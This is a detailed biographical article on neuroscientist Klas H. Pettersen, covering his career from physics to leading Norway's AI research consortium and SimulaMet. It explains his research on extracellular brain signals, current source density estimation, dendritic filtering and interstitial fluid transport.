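# Klas H. Pettersen: from computational neuroscience to leading Norway's AI research consortium

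## Education, career and the ideas behind the work

Klas H. Pettersen is a Norwegian physicist and computational neuroscientist who has directed SimulaMet, a research centre in Oslo, since 1 August 2025. Computational neuroscience is the study of the brain with mathematical models and computer simulation. From 2019 to 2025 he was chief executive of NORA, the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium, a network of universities, university colleges and research institutes. Before that he spent more than a decade in brain research, much of it on the weak electrical signals that nerve cells produce in the surrounding tissue.

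Simula (2025), the research group to which SimulaMet belongs, announced Pettersen's appointment as SimulaMet's director on 9 April 2025. SimulaMet's *About* page still listed Pettersen as director in July 2026. OpenSanctions' *Klas Henning Pettersen*, a database entry that reproduces company-register data on executives of state-owned companies, also lists Pettersen in the post, under the Norwegian title *daglig leder* (managing director). However, Simula's *Leadership* page still listed Olav Lysne as SimulaMet's director in January 2026, and Norway Summit's *Klas Pettersen*, a speaker biography from an event organiser, still describes Pettersen as CEO of NORA. Both pages are most likely out of date.

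### From physics to neuroscience

Pettersen took a master's degree in physics at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The University of Oslo dates the degree to 2000. It carries the title *sivilingeniør*, literally "civil engineer", which Norwegians use for engineers of many kinds. This explains why dScience, a data science centre at the University of Oslo, describes Pettersen as a civil engineer in physics. He studied quantum mechanics and relativity. dScience also mentions a "diploma" in quantum mechanics, probably meaning his final thesis, but doesn't give its title.

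Neither subject was of much direct use in his later work. The physics of brain signals is classical and uses the nineteenth-century laws of electricity and magnetism, simplified for slow changes. Pettersen presumably brought the mathematics with him from NTNU, along with practice in turning a physical system into equations.

Pettersen worked briefly in consulting at a multinational firm between his physics degree and his doctorate, according to Simula. Norway Summit names the firm as Accenture. Neither source gives dates, but the dates of his degrees suggest he worked there in the early 2000s.

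Pettersen received a doctorate in 2007 from the Norwegian University of Life Sciences (then UMB, now NMBU). Norway Summit, dScience and the University of Oslo call the field computational neuroscience, while Simula calls it theoretical neuroscience. The two terms largely overlap, though "theoretical" emphasizes the equations and "computational" emphasizes solving them by computer. According to Simula, Pettersen spent part of the doctoral period at Harvard Medical School in Boston. This claim rests on one sentence from an employer, which gives no year or host laboratory. Norway Summit doesn't mention Harvard, but its biography is too short for the omission to count as evidence against the stay.

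From 2008 to 2013 Pettersen worked at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences (NMBU), first as a postdoctoral researcher and then as a research scientist. According to Norway Summit, he belonged to the university's computational biology group and later also to its Center for Integrative Genetics. The handbook chapter *Extracellular spikes and current-source density analysis* (Pettersen, Lindén and colleagues, 2010) gives his address as NMBU's Department of Mathematical Sciences and Technology. It lists the genetics centre only for Gaute Einevoll, a physicist and long-standing co-author, which fits with Pettersen joining it later. NMBU also pictured the two together, with Pettersen as "researcher", in an article for general readers about a method for interpreting signals from brain cells.

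Pettersen was then a research scientist at the University of Oslo's Faculty of Medicine from 2014 to 2019, working on brain processes and brain disease. According to Norway Summit, he was a visiting scholar at the University of California San Diego in 2015. Simula lists undated "research stays" there. Anders Dale, a co-author of the 2010 chapter, worked at San Diego, so Pettersen's connection there went back at least five years before the 2015 visit. It is unclear whether he had visited before then.

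In 2019 Pettersen moved from research into management, though not entirely. *Electric Brain Signals* (2024), a textbook on which he is the fifth of six authors, describes him as CEO of NORA and an active researcher in computational neuroscience and AI.

Most of this chronology comes from biographies issued by employers and event organisers. They agree on nearly everything, but this is weak confirmation because Simula and Norway Summit describe the NTNU degree in almost the same words, which suggests a shared source, perhaps written by Pettersen. This matters little for job titles and years, since former colleagues could easily spot a false one. Simula's description of Pettersen as "a key contributor" to Norway's AI initiatives is less reliable, because Simula was introducing its own new director.

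### How a neuron produces current

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a body and long, thin branches. Branches called dendrites receive input from other neurons, and another branch, the axon, carries the cell's output. A membrane separates the salty fluid inside the cell from the salty fluid outside. Both fluids contain ions, which are atoms or molecules with an electric charge. Because the membrane conducts poorly, the cell can maintain a voltage across it, called the membrane potential, of some tens of millivolts.

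Current flows when ions cross the membrane, mostly through protein pores called ion channels. At a synapse, the contact point between two neurons, a chemical from the sending cell opens channels in the receiving one, and the ions that pass through slightly shift its membrane potential. If the combined inputs shift it far enough in the right direction, the neuron fires an action potential, a brief, large swing in the membrane potential that travels along the axon and activates synapses on other cells. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out equations for the action potential from the electrical properties of the membrane and its channels. Halnes and colleagues explain that these equations, together with Wilfrid Rall's work on how dendrites combine their inputs, remain the standard way to model a neuron.

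Electric current flows in a closed loop. When positive ions enter a dendrite at a synapse, current runs along the inside of the dendrite, leaves through the membrane elsewhere, and returns through the fluid outside. The inward and outward currents cancel over the whole cell but not at each point on the membrane, and the return current through the fluid lets an instrument detect the neuron without touching it.

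### What an electrode outside the cell records

The extracellular potential is the voltage that an electrode records in the tissue outside neurons, relative to a reference point elsewhere. Differences between two points outside the cells are typically far below a millivolt, about a hundred times smaller than the voltage across a membrane. *LFPy*, a paper Pettersen co-wrote on simulation software, attributes this to the low electrical resistance of the fluid between the cells. Although this fluid fills less than a fifth of the tissue, current passes through it without building up much voltage.

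Researchers split this signal by frequency. The high-frequency part contains spikes, the brief voltage changes that action potentials cause in the fluid outside neurons. A spike is fairly easy to interpret because it means a neuron near the electrode has fired. The low-frequency part is the local field potential (LFP), to which many neurons contribute. (Some authors use "LFP" for the entire extracellular potential, a usage that Halnes and colleagues reject.) Electrodes on the scalp record the electroencephalogram (EEG), which also originates in neural currents.

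Halnes and colleagues simulated a fifth of a second of activity in one cell from a rat's cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. The spike near the cell was on the order of 100 microvolts (millionths of a volt). The neuron contributed a fraction of a microvolt to the LFP and around a tenth of a nanovolt to the EEG, the latter roughly a million times smaller than the spike. A single neuron's signal is therefore too small to detect on the scalp. Any EEG that a doctor can read is the sum of signals from a huge number of cells, and the LFP is also a sum, but over a smaller neighbourhood.

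Halnes and colleagues point out that extracellular recordings are hard to interpret because an electrode picks up the summed signals of many neurons. Each neuron's contribution depends on its shape and its position relative to the electrode, and the experimenter usually knows neither. Muscle activity and the recording equipment add noise. For these reasons, they write, neuroscientists have mostly used the recordings to time spikes from a few nearby cells, and have interpreted the rest of the signal by rules of thumb, some of them wrong.

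### Forward models and inverse problems

A forward model calculates the signal that an instrument would record for a given pattern of neural activity. For electrodes in the brain, a computer first divides each model neuron into many short compartments and calculates the current through the membrane of each one. It then calculates the voltage that these currents together produce at the electrode.

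The second step rests on a short formula. If the tissue conducts equally well everywhere and in all directions, a small source of current *I* at distance *r* from the electrode produces the voltage

*V* = *I* / (4π*σr*)

where *σ* is the conductivity of the tissue. Current leaving the cell counts as positive and current entering it as negative, and the model adds up the contributions of all compartments. Far from the neuron, *r* is nearly the same for every compartment, so the positive and negative terms almost cancel and the signal fades quickly. Real tissue is less uniform than the formula requires. Halnes and colleagues begin with constant conductivity because it makes the theory much simpler, and afterwards extend the theory to conductivity that varies with position, direction or signal frequency.

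In an inverse problem, the researcher has the recording and wants to estimate the activity that produced it. The same formula shows why this is harder. A current of 1 nanoampere at a distance of 50 micrometres gives the same voltage as a current of 2 nanoamperes at 100 micrometres. The forward calculation gives one voltage for each arrangement of currents, but infinitely many arrangements can give that same voltage. A second electrode at another distance would distinguish between the two currents in this example, but brain tissue contains far more possible sources than any probe has contacts, so many arrangements would still fit the recordings. To get a single answer, the researcher has to add assumptions about where the currents can lie or how smoothly they vary, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on those assumptions.

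With a forward model, a researcher can simulate activity in a piece of cortex, calculate the resulting recording, and see which features of the activity affect it. For example, Halnes and colleagues report that biophysical modelling shows an LFP in one layer of the cortex need not come from neurons with their cell bodies in that layer, although many neuroscientists have assumed it does. A neuron's dendrites can reach into other layers and pass current through their membranes there.

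Simulated recordings are also good test cases for inverse methods, because the true activity is known. Some inverse methods start from a forward model. Halnes and colleagues give the example of a method for estimating the current source density (CSD), which Pettersen and co-workers published in 2006, a year before his doctorate. The CSD is the net current entering or leaving the space outside cells, per unit volume, at each point in the tissue.

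### Machine learning and research consortia

Everything described so far is what Halnes and colleagues call mechanistic modelling, which explains a phenomenon by the physical processes that cause it. They distinguish it from descriptive or statistical modelling, which aims for a compact mathematical account of the data. Machine learning is mostly statistical. In its most common form, a programmer chooses a flexible mathematical function with many adjustable numbers and supplies examples with correct answers, such as microscope images that an expert has labelled. An algorithm adjusts the numbers step by step to bring the function's outputs closer to the answers. The programmer then tests the function on new examples, because a function can fit its training examples very well and still fail on others.

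Deep learning is machine learning with functions made of many successive layers of simple units, which engineers often call neurons. An artificial neuron adds up numbers and passes on a result. Unlike a biological neuron, it has no membrane or ions, and nothing about it corresponds to an extracellular potential. SimulaMet's *Klas Pettersen* staff page lists machine learning, deep learning and computational neuroscience among his research interests.

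The two approaches can also be combined. A forward model can produce thousands of simulated recordings, each labelled with the true activity, to train a learning algorithm. But if the simulation leaves out something that matters in real tissue, the algorithm will learn from data with the same omission.

In a research consortium, independent institutions keep their own staff and budgets but share work that is easier to do jointly, such as courses, conferences and contact with government. NORA brings together Norwegian institutions in artificial intelligence, machine learning and robotics. Norway Summit lists eight universities, three university colleges and four research institutes among NORA's members. dScience lists one fewer university college, presumably because it counted at a different time.

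The University of Oslo lists Pettersen's duties as CEO of NORA. He headed the secretariat, the small office that runs daily business, and developed joint projects and strategies with the partners. He also dealt with public authorities and funding agencies, shared information among the members, and arranged open meeting places for them. The list includes no power to direct research at a member university, so he would have found it hard to carry out a plan that the partners did not want.

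## Modelling the electrical signals of neurons

Pettersen completed his doctoral thesis, *Electric potentials of the brain and the underlying neural activity*, in 2007. Science theses in Norway usually combine several papers with a common introduction. Citations of the thesis don't list its papers, but judging by dates and subjects, they probably include a 2006 paper on estimating the current source density (CSD) and perhaps two from 2008, one on the size and shape of spikes and the other on recordings from a population of neurons. Pettersen is the first author of all three and Gaute Einevoll the last. In neuroscience, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually led the group, so the order fits a doctoral student and a supervisor. On a related 2007 paper about separating the signals of intermingled groups of neurons, Einevoll was the first of six authors and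 Pettersen the second.

### Why a neuron's shape matters

All these papers build on the point-source formula, φ = *I* / (4π*σr*), where φ is the extracellular potential at distance *r* from a current *I*. In the 2010 handbook chapter, Pettersen and colleagues set the conductivity *σ* at 0.3 siemens per metre. A current of +1 nanoampere that leaves a neuron 50 micrometres from the electrode then produces about 5.3 microvolts. The same amount of current has to enter the neuron somewhere else, which reduces the signal. The remaining signal is about 0.9 microvolts if the current enters 60 micrometres from the electrode, 2.7 microvolts at 100 micrometres, and 4.8 microvolts at 500 micrometres. With the outgoing current at a fixed distance, the signal depends on how far the return current is from the electrode, which in turn depends on the length and arrangement of the dendrites.

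A model neuron with a single compartment produces no extracellular potential, because its inward and outward currents coincide. Two compartments are enough to produce one, but the signal has the same time course everywhere, because the current that enters one compartment leaves through the other. The chapter compares this minimal model with a realistic one, a pyramidal neuron (a large cortical cell with one long main dendrite) whose shape was taken from a cell in a cat's visual cortex. The simulation activated one synapse far out on the main dendrite. Near the synapse, the potential was negative and lasted 4.2 milliseconds at half its peak. Near the cell body, almost a millimetre away, it was positive and lasted longer, 7.1 milliseconds, because the dendrite had smoothed the current on the way.

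The chapter also warns against confusing the potential inside a cell with the related potential outside it, and compares the two to passenger counts on the Oslo metro. The membrane potential at the cell body is like the number of passengers in Oslo Central Station. The extracellular potential is more like the count an observer with binoculars would get by watching people go in and out of a few neighbouring stations.

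According to the chapter, the formula's assumption of uniform conductivity is roughly right for the grey matter of the cortex. White matter conducts less well, and its conductivity depends on direction. In 2010 researchers still disagreed about whether conductivity varies with frequency, because some laboratories had measured a negligible effect and others a substantial one.

### Estimating the current source density

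An LFP recording mixes near and distant currents, so researchers often convert it into an estimate of the CSD, which is easier to tie to a particular depth. They insert a thin probe with equally spaced contacts straight down through the layers of the cortex and record the potential at each depth *z*. The traditional estimate is −*σ* times the second derivative of the potential with depth. For contacts a distance *h* apart, this becomes

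*C*(*z*) = −*σ* [φ(*z* + *h*) − 2φ(*z*) + φ(*z* − *h*)] / *h*²

Suppose three neighbouring contacts, 0.1 millimetres apart, record −0.1, −0.2 and −0.1 millivolts. The bracket is then +0.2 millivolts, and the estimate at the middle contact is −6 microamperes per cubic millimetre. The minus sign indicates a sink, where current leaves the extracellular fluid and enters cells.

This calculation assumes that the activity extends sideways without limit, so that the potential changes only with depth. Activity is often confined to a cortical column, a patch of tissue less than about a millimetre wide. Above and below such a patch the potential falls off along a curve, even where no current crosses any membrane, and the formula wrongly converts this curvature into current. False sinks then appear above and below a real source. Nicholson and Freeman had pointed out the problem in 1975 and recommended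 recording in all three dimensions, which was technically demanding. The traditional formula also requires a neighbouring contact on each side, so it gives no estimate at the top and bottom contacts without an extra step.

Pettersen, Devor and colleagues (2006), in *Current-source density estimation based on inversion of electrostatic forward solution*, proposed what they called the inverse CSD method. Pettersen is the first of five authors. The method starts by assuming a form for the sources, with one unknown strength for each contact. In the simplest version, a thin horizontal disc of radius *R* lies at the depth of each contact. Electrostatic theory then gives the potential that a disc at depth *z*ₖ produces at a contact at depth *z*ⱼ, per unit of CSD:

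*F*ⱼₖ = (*h* / 2*σ*) [√((*z*ⱼ − *z*ₖ)² + *R*²) − |*z*ⱼ − *z*ₖ|]

With contacts 0.1 millimetres apart and *σ* = 0.3, a disc of radius 0.2 millimetres carrying 1 microampere per cubic millimetre adds about 33 microvolts at its own contact, 21 at the next and 14 at the one after that. These numbers fill a square table, the matrix *F*. The recorded potentials φ and the unknown strengths *C* satisfy φ = *FC*, so the researcher inverts *F* to calculate *C* = *F*⁻¹φ. The traditional method is the special case in which the discs are infinitely wide, which is unrealistic.

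In the 2006 paper, Pettersen and colleagues also tried two smoother versions, one with a constant CSD in each layer and one with a curve (a cubic spline) running through the depths. In model calculations, where the true sources were known, the traditional method made significant errors for sources narrower than about a millimetre. The inverse methods gave excellent estimates when the researchers supplied the correct width and conductivity. In an experiment, the width has to be guessed or measured separately, and a wrong value distorts the profile. If the conductivity is uniform, a value 20 per cent too high makes every estimated current 20 per cent too large but doesn't change the pattern. Abrupt changes in conductivity, however, could cause sizable errors even for wider sources. The researchers also compared the methods on recordings from the part of a rat's cortex that responds to its whiskers.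 Nobody knows the true currents there, so the comparison illustrates the method but doesn't test its accuracy.

Pettersen, Espen Hagen and Einevoll published a harder test in 2008. They simulated 1,040 pyramidal neurons with cell bodies in a cylinder 0.4 millimetres high and wide, and calculated the potential at 23 points along its axis. According to Pettersen and colleagues in the handbook chapter, the traditional method produced false sinks and sources above and below the real ones and underestimated the real ones by about half. The inverse method came close to the truth. Its assumed width of 0.4 millimetres was somewhat too small, since dendrites carried current beyond the cylinder, but it was close enough that the error had little effect.

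In the same simulation, multi-unit activity, the high-frequency signal from an unknown number of spiking neurons near the electrode, grew as the firing rate to the power 3/4, so sixteen times as many spikes gave only eight times the signal. Researchers had often assumed that the signal was proportional to the number of spikes per second. It grew more slowly because each spike has a negative and a positive phase, and at high rates the phases of different spikes overlap and partly cancel. Raising the signal to the power 4/3 gave better estimates of the firing rate, but the chapter leaves open whether the rule extends beyond the cases studied.

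Łeski and co-workers extended the inverse approach to a three-dimensional grid of 140 contacts, 110 of which lay on the outside, where the traditional method doesn't work. *Revealing the distribution of transmembrane currents along the dendritic tree* applies kernel CSD, a later method of the same family, to the currents along a single neuron.

### Which neurons produce large spikes

In their other 2008 paper, in *Biophysical Journal*, Pettersen (the first author) and Einevoll investigated why some neurons are easier to record than others, and why a spike looks broader from further away. They imposed the same action potential on the cell bodies of different model neurons and calculated the resulting spike outside the cell, so any difference had to come from the dendrites. The models included a pyramidal cell, a smaller star-shaped (stellate) cell, and simplified neurons made of a ball and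 one or more sticks.

In the handbook chapter, Pettersen and colleagues report that the spike 60 micrometres from the cell body was about 40 microvolts for the pyramidal cell and 10 for the stellate cell. (The chapter prints millivolts, evidently by mistake.) During an action potential the cell body drives current into its dendrites, and more current flows into thick dendrites. As a rule of thumb, spike size is roughly proportional to the total cross-sectional area of the dendrites where they join the cell body. For these two cells the rule predicts a spike-size ratio of 4.5, while the simulations gave 3.3 at 20 micrometres, rising to 4.0 at 100. A variant of the theory for short distances predicts 3.3, matching the simulation at 20 micrometres. Electrodes will therefore tend to pick up neurons with many thick dendrites from further away, so these neurons may be overrepresented in recordings.

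The broadening has a related cause. Fast changes in voltage leak out through the membrane sooner than slow ones, so their return current stays closer to the cell body. For a very long dendrite two micrometres thick, the average return distance was 317 micrometres at 100 hertz (cycles per second) and 103 micrometres at 1,000 hertz. When the outgoing and returning currents are close together, their signals start to cancel at a shorter distance from the cell. The high frequencies therefore fade first, which leaves a broader spike. The simulations show that dendrites alone can produce this effect, called low-pass filtering, which some researchers had attributed to the tissue between the neuron and the electrode. They don't rule out a contribution from the tissue.

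The theory treats dendrites as passive cables, but real dendrites have voltage-sensitive channels. Carl Gold and co-workers had included such channels in models of cells from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The spikes in these models also broadened with distance, and their amplitude decreased in a similar way, which suggests that the passive theory captures the main effect.

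In the 2010 paper *Intrinsic dendritic filtering gives low-pass power spectra of local field potentials*, Lindén, Pettersen and Einevoll found the same filtering in the LFP. The current that produces the LFP starts at synapses instead of the cell body, but it also returns closer to its origin at high frequencies.

### How far away an electrode can hear

The next question was how large a region of tissue contributes to an LFP. Experimenters had reported conflicting distances. Henrik Lindén led the study *Modeling the spatial reach of the LFP*, published in *Neuron* in 2011. The European research project BrainScaleS lists Pettersen as fourth of seven authors in its *Publications of Pettersen, K.H*. The group simulated neurons around an electrode and varied the correlation between their inputs, or how much the inputs rose and fell together.

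*Tapping the brain orchestra*, a Norwegian University of Life Sciences interview with Einevoll, reports that an electrode picks up only cells within about 0.3 millimetres when neurons are out of step. The article puts the density of the tissue at up to 100,000 nerve cells per cubic millimetre, so a sphere of that radius could hold about 11,000. When the cells are in step, the electrode can pick up signals from much farther away. The extent of the correlated activity then determines the size of the contributing region, according to b4brain (2011), a blog that covered the study.

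Much of this follows from simple addition. The signals of 100 unrelated neurons partly cancel, so their total is typically only ten times the signal of one neuron. If the neurons rise and fall together, the total is 100 times that of one neuron. Distant neurons contribute little individually, but there are many of them, so correlation increases their combined weight. An LFP therefore has no fixed reach. Two electrodes half a millimetre apart may record similar signals because both pick up the same cells or because two separate groups of cells receive similar input. It may not be possible to tell which from the recordings alone. A 2013 follow-up led by Łeski, with Pettersen as the fourth of five authors, examined how the reach depends on frequency.

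In the university's article, Einevoll suggested that implanted electrodes might one day detect an approaching epileptic seizure and stop it with an electrical current. Pettersen compared this to the electrodes that surgeons already implant to reduce trembling in Parkinson's disease. The study itself was about how to interpret a signal and did not test any treatment.

### Power laws and electrical noise

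Pettersen returned to dendritic filtering in *Power Laws from Linear Neuronal Cable Theory* (2014), a study of electrical noise that he wrote as first author with Lindén and two others. Researchers describe such noise by its power spectrum, which shows how much of the signal's power lies at each frequency *f*. In many neural recordings, power at high frequencies falls roughly as 1/*f*^α, a pattern called a power law. With α = 2, for example, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. Some scientists had taken this pattern as a sign of complex behaviour in whole networks of neurons. The paper offered a simpler possible origin in the physics of single cells. The idea dates back at least to a 2011 conference poster by Pettersen and colleagues, titled *The ball and stick neuron model accounts both for microscopic and macroscopic power laws*.

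Pettersen, Lindén and colleagues (2013), in *On 1/f^alpha power laws originating from linear neuronal cable theory*, an earlier version of the paper, set out the calculation. The model is a ball for the cell body and a stick for the dendrite. The voltage *V* across the membrane of the stick follows the cable equation,

*λ*² ∂²*V*/∂*x*² = *τ* ∂*V*/∂*t* + *V*

where *x* is the position along the stick, *λ* the distance over which a steady voltage fades, and *τ* the time the membrane takes to respond. Small random currents enter everywhere. An input far from the cell body loses its high frequencies on the way, and a nearby one keeps more of them. Any single input gives no power law, but the sum of inputs from all distances does. If the input is white noise, with equal power at all frequencies, and at least partly uncorrelated, α approaches 1/2 for the current through the cell body's membrane,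 3/2 for the neuron's contribution to the EEG, and 2 for the membrane potential at the cell body.

These limits apply at very high frequencies, which experiments rarely reach. To compare the model with data, the group therefore simulated a pyramidal neuron, which gave α = 1.61 for the membrane potential and 0.15 for the current at 1,000 hertz. Experiments had found about 2.6 for the potential in living animals, 2.4 for the potential in cell cultures, and 1.1 for the current. Both model values are too low by about one. If the input is pink noise, whose power falls as 1/*f*, its exponent of 1 is added to the model's values, giving 2.61 and 1.15.

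The agreement is impressive because one assumption corrects two different measurements, but it doesn't prove that the assumption is true. Pettersen and colleagues acknowledge that correlated inputs with an exponent of about 1/2 would fit about equally well. They prefer uncorrelated pink noise from ion channels because several experiments had measured such noise in potassium channels, and because drugs that block synapses left the exponent unchanged in slices of rat cortex. However, the drugs did reduce the overall strength of the noise, which ion channels can explain only if the drugs also affected them indirectly. The group also suggests that one particular potassium channel, called BK, may be the source, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

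The case for the EEG is weaker. The pyramidal model with pink noise predicts an exponent of 2.25, while recordings, which reached only 100 hertz, had given values between 1 and 2. Shorter dendrites would lower the predicted exponent, but the comparison also assumes that network activity doesn't alter the pattern. The model's passive membrane is probably less of a problem at these frequencies. According to earlier theory, active channels make little difference above 200 hertz when the cell is close to rest.

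### LFPy and *Electric Brain Signals*

The studies of spikes and LFPs all needed the same forward model, and LFPy made it available as free software. The user specifies a neuron's branching shape, membrane properties and synaptic inputs, and the positions of the electrode contacts. The NEURON simulator computes the membrane currents, and LFPy uses them to calculate the voltage at each contact, including both spikes and the LFP. LFPy can treat the current from a piece of dendrite as coming from a point or as spread along a line. The line model is more realistic close to the cell.

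*LFPy* cites the 2008 papers among the work that brought realistic neuron shapes into such calculations. Pettersen's part in the software is less clear, but he seems to have contributed more to the method than to the code. BrainScaleS's *Publications of Pettersen, K. H* (2016) lists him fifth of the paper's six authors, after Lindén, Hagen, Łeski and Eivind Norheim. The biographies in *Electric Brain Signals* call Hagen and Torbjørn Ness developers of LFPy and mention the tool in Einevoll's entry, but not in Pettersen's.

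*Electric Brain Signals*, the 2024 textbook that Pettersen co-wrote, brings this research together. Halnes and colleagues first develop the theory of currents in neurons and potentials in tissue, including the CSD, and then apply it to one kind of recording at a time. The chapter on spikes covers their size, how they change with distance, and how to estimate firing rates from multi-unit activity. The LFP chapter covers spatial reach, dendritic filtering and power laws. Readers can download the simulation code and change the models.

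The book also adds much to the papers from Pettersen's years at NMBU, including models of the skull and scalp for EEG, magnetic recordings, and the effects of voltage-sensitive channels in dendrites, which the early theory had left out. Another chapter covers voltages that arise when ions diffuse through the fluid between cells, which the standard forward model ignores. Ion movement became one of Pettersen's research subjects at the University of Oslo.

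## Brain fluid, ion transport and machine learning at the University of Oslo

Models of spikes and LFPs usually treat the ion concentrations in and around a neuron as constant. This works for events that last milliseconds, but over seconds active neurons change the fluid around them. They release potassium with every action potential, and intense activity can raise the concentration outside the cells, normally about 3 millimolar (thousandths of a mole per litre), by several millimolar. Researchers often place the limit of healthy function between 8 and 12 millimolar. Pettersen's best-documented work at the Faculty of Medicine was about how dissolved substances move through this fluid, a subject he had taken up shortly before he arrived there.

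### Potassium and astrocytes

*Electrodiffusive Model for Astrocytic and Neuronal Ion Concentration Dynamics* (Halnes, Østby and colleagues, December 2013) models how astrocytes, a type of support cell, remove excess potassium. Pettersen was the third of five authors, all at NMBU, and the paper came out just before his move. Orkand had discovered in 1966 that astrocytes take up potassium where there is too much, pass it along their interior and release it elsewhere. In 2013, researchers still disagreed about how much this process, called spatial buffering, contributes compared with storage inside astrocytes and diffusion through the fluid outside.

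The cable equation is unsuitable for this problem because it tracks voltage and holds concentrations constant. The 2013 model instead calculates the flux *j* of each ion with the Nernst–Planck equation,

*j* = −(*D*/*λ*²) [∂*c*/∂*x* + (*zc*/*ψ*) ∂*V*/∂*x*]

where *c* is the ion's concentration, *z* its charge number, *D* its diffusion constant in free solution, *V* the voltage, and *ψ* a constant of about 26 millivolts. The first term in the bracket describes diffusion from high to low concentration, and the second describes drift in the electric field. Here *λ* is the tortuosity, which accounts for obstacles in the ion's path. It is 1.6 outside the cells and 3.2 inside, so obstacles slow diffusion about 2.6-fold outside and 10-fold inside. The model calculates the membrane potential from the ions' total charge on each side of the membrane, which keeps voltage and concentrations consistent.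 In some long simulations of heart cells, concentrations had drifted to unrealistic values while the voltage still looked normal.

The model represents the tissue as one average astrocyte, shaped like a cable and coated with extracellular fluid. To imitate active neurons, the researchers added potassium to the fluid at one end and removed an equal amount of sodium. They assumed that potassium there averaged about 10 millimolar and set the rate to produce that level.

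Once the system had settled, about a third of the incoming potassium left within the active zone. The rest travelled further, mostly inside the astrocyte. The excess potassium had raised the astrocyte's membrane potential to about −59 millivolts in the active zone. This change increased potassium uptake and transport inside the cell, reduced transport through the fluid outside, and helped the cell release potassium where the concentration was low. The model allows transport along one dimension only and doesn't simulate individual neurons.

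### Diffusion or flow between cells

The fluid between brain cells also contains waste, including amyloid β, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease. Other organs drain waste through lymph vessels, but the interior of the brain has none. In 2012, Jeffrey Iliff, Maiken Nedergaard and co-workers proposed that fluid enters the tissue from spaces around arteries, flows between the cells, and carries waste out along veins. This is called the glymphatic hypothesis, a name that combines "lymphatic" with "glia", the support cells that include astrocytes. Astrocytes have many aquaporin-4 water channels where they surround blood vessels. Mice without these channels cleared amyloid β less efficiently.

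*Interstitial solute transport in 3D reconstructed neuropil occurs by diffusion* (Holter, Kehlet and colleagues, 2017) tested the middle step, the flow between cells. Pettersen was the last and corresponding author, with an address at the University of Oslo's GliaLab. According to the contribution statement, he helped design the research, carry it out and write the paper. Three of his co-authors worked at Simula Research Laboratory, part of the group he joined eight years later.

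The study used a published reconstruction of a block of rat hippocampus about 4 micrometres wide, made from electron microscope images. Preparing tissue for the microscope changes its volume, so the makers of the reconstruction had enlarged the gaps between cells from 8 to about 20 per cent of the total volume. Holter and colleagues compared two versions, one with more of its fluid in narrow sheets between two membranes and one with more in the wider tunnels where three or more cells meet. They divided the fluid space into as many as 84 million tetrahedra and solved the equations for slow, viscous flow around rigid, watertight cells.

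They imposed a pressure gradient of 1 mmHg per millimetre to drive the flow. Reported gradients in the brain are typically below 0.01 mmHg per millimetre, although nobody could measure the relevant gradient, between neighbouring vessels. Because speed is proportional to the gradient, the high value favoured flow. Even so, the fluid moved at an average of only 9 nanometres per second in the version with more sheets and 12.2 in the one with more tunnels. Half of it would need several hundred minutes to travel 100 micrometres, a distance a tracer in sleeping mice had covered in about 20 minutes.

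The Péclet number compares transport by flow with transport by diffusion:

*Pe* = *Lv* / *D**

Here *L* is the distance between a small artery and a small vein (238 micrometres), *v* is the flow speed, and *D** is the diffusion constant in brain tissue. Diffusion dominates when *Pe* is well below 1. For potassium, *D** is 770 square micrometres per second, taken from the 2013 model, and *Pe* is about 0.004. For 70-kilodalton dextran, a large sugar polymer, *D** is 8.4 and *Pe* is about 0.35. Flow therefore matters more for large molecules, but diffusion still outweighs it. Doubling the pressure gradient raises *Pe* for dextran to 0.69.

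The result depends on the tissue's permeability, or how easily fluid passes through it under pressure. Holter and colleagues calculated a permeability of 11 to 15 square nanometres, while earlier estimates ranged from 720 to 4,000. At one of those earlier values, 1,280, the Péclet number for the large dextran would be about 30, and flow would dominate diffusion. Most of the higher values came from experiments in which researchers injected fluid into the brain. Holter and colleagues argue that the injected fluid can push tissue aside or escape along blood vessels, making the tissue seem more permeable than it is. In a small piece of their reconstruction where gaps took up 32 per cent of the volume, the permeability was still only about 70 square nanometres.

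However, *Analysis of convective and diffusive transport in the brain interstitium* notes that Jin and co-workers calculated a tissue permeability 60 times higher from the same microscopy data. Jin's group also concluded that diffusion could explain the tracer experiments, so that conclusion is better supported than any particular permeability value.

Holter and colleagues accepted part of the glymphatic hypothesis, that fluid flows along blood vessels. They proposed that waste diffuses the short distance to a vessel before this flow carries it away. Aquaporin-4 might help the flow along vessels, which would explain the result in mice that lack this protein.

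### The glymphatic dispute since 2017

In 2018, *Aquaporin-4-dependent glymphatic solute transport in the rodent brain* defended the hypothesis. It accepted that diffusion is enough to explain transport on the smallest scales, between a few vessels, but argued that flow through the tissue as a whole could still contribute. A critical review from 2022, *The glymphatic hypothesis*, found no published experiment that demonstrated flow between the cells of undisturbed grey matter, but abundant evidence for diffusion. It acknowledged that diffusion alone can't explain all the tracer movement in brain scans, but suggested that flow along vessels might account for the rest.

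The most detailed reply came from Guo, Quirk and colleagues (2025) at the University of Rochester, who argue in *Advection and diffusion in perivascular and extracellular spaces in the brain* that diffusion is less effective than it seems. Holter and colleagues had set the concentration at the vessel to zero in their diffusion calculations, as if the flow there removed waste instantly. Guo and colleagues used a realistic flow speed along the vessel and found that waste accumulated around it, slowing further diffusion from the tissue.

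When Guo and colleagues added a slow flow between cells, their model matched tracer measurements from rats. The best fit had a permeability of 3,000 square nanometres, at least 200 times the value from the 2017 study. The average speed was about 12 micrometres per hour, or 3 nanometres per second, which is no faster than the 2017 estimates. The two groups therefore disagree less about the fluid's speed than about how much pressure it needs and what such a slow flow can achieve. Guo and colleagues also compared flow with diffusion at each point. Diffusion dominated in most of the tissue, but flow dominated near small arteries close to the brain's surface and changed the overall pattern of clearance. They therefore consider a single Péclet number for the whole region misleading.

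A second model covered about a third of a mouse brain. Without flow between cells, 78 per cent of its simulations needed a total pressure drop of more than 1 mmHg, which Guo and colleagues consider unrealistic, compared with 6.5 per cent when such flow was included. However, the simulations without flow between cells forced the fluid through narrow spaces around capillaries, and nobody knows whether these spaces exist. The high permeability was also inferred from tracer data, not measured directly. Guo and colleagues make a good case that slow flow would explain the observations, but the flow itself is very hard to measure.

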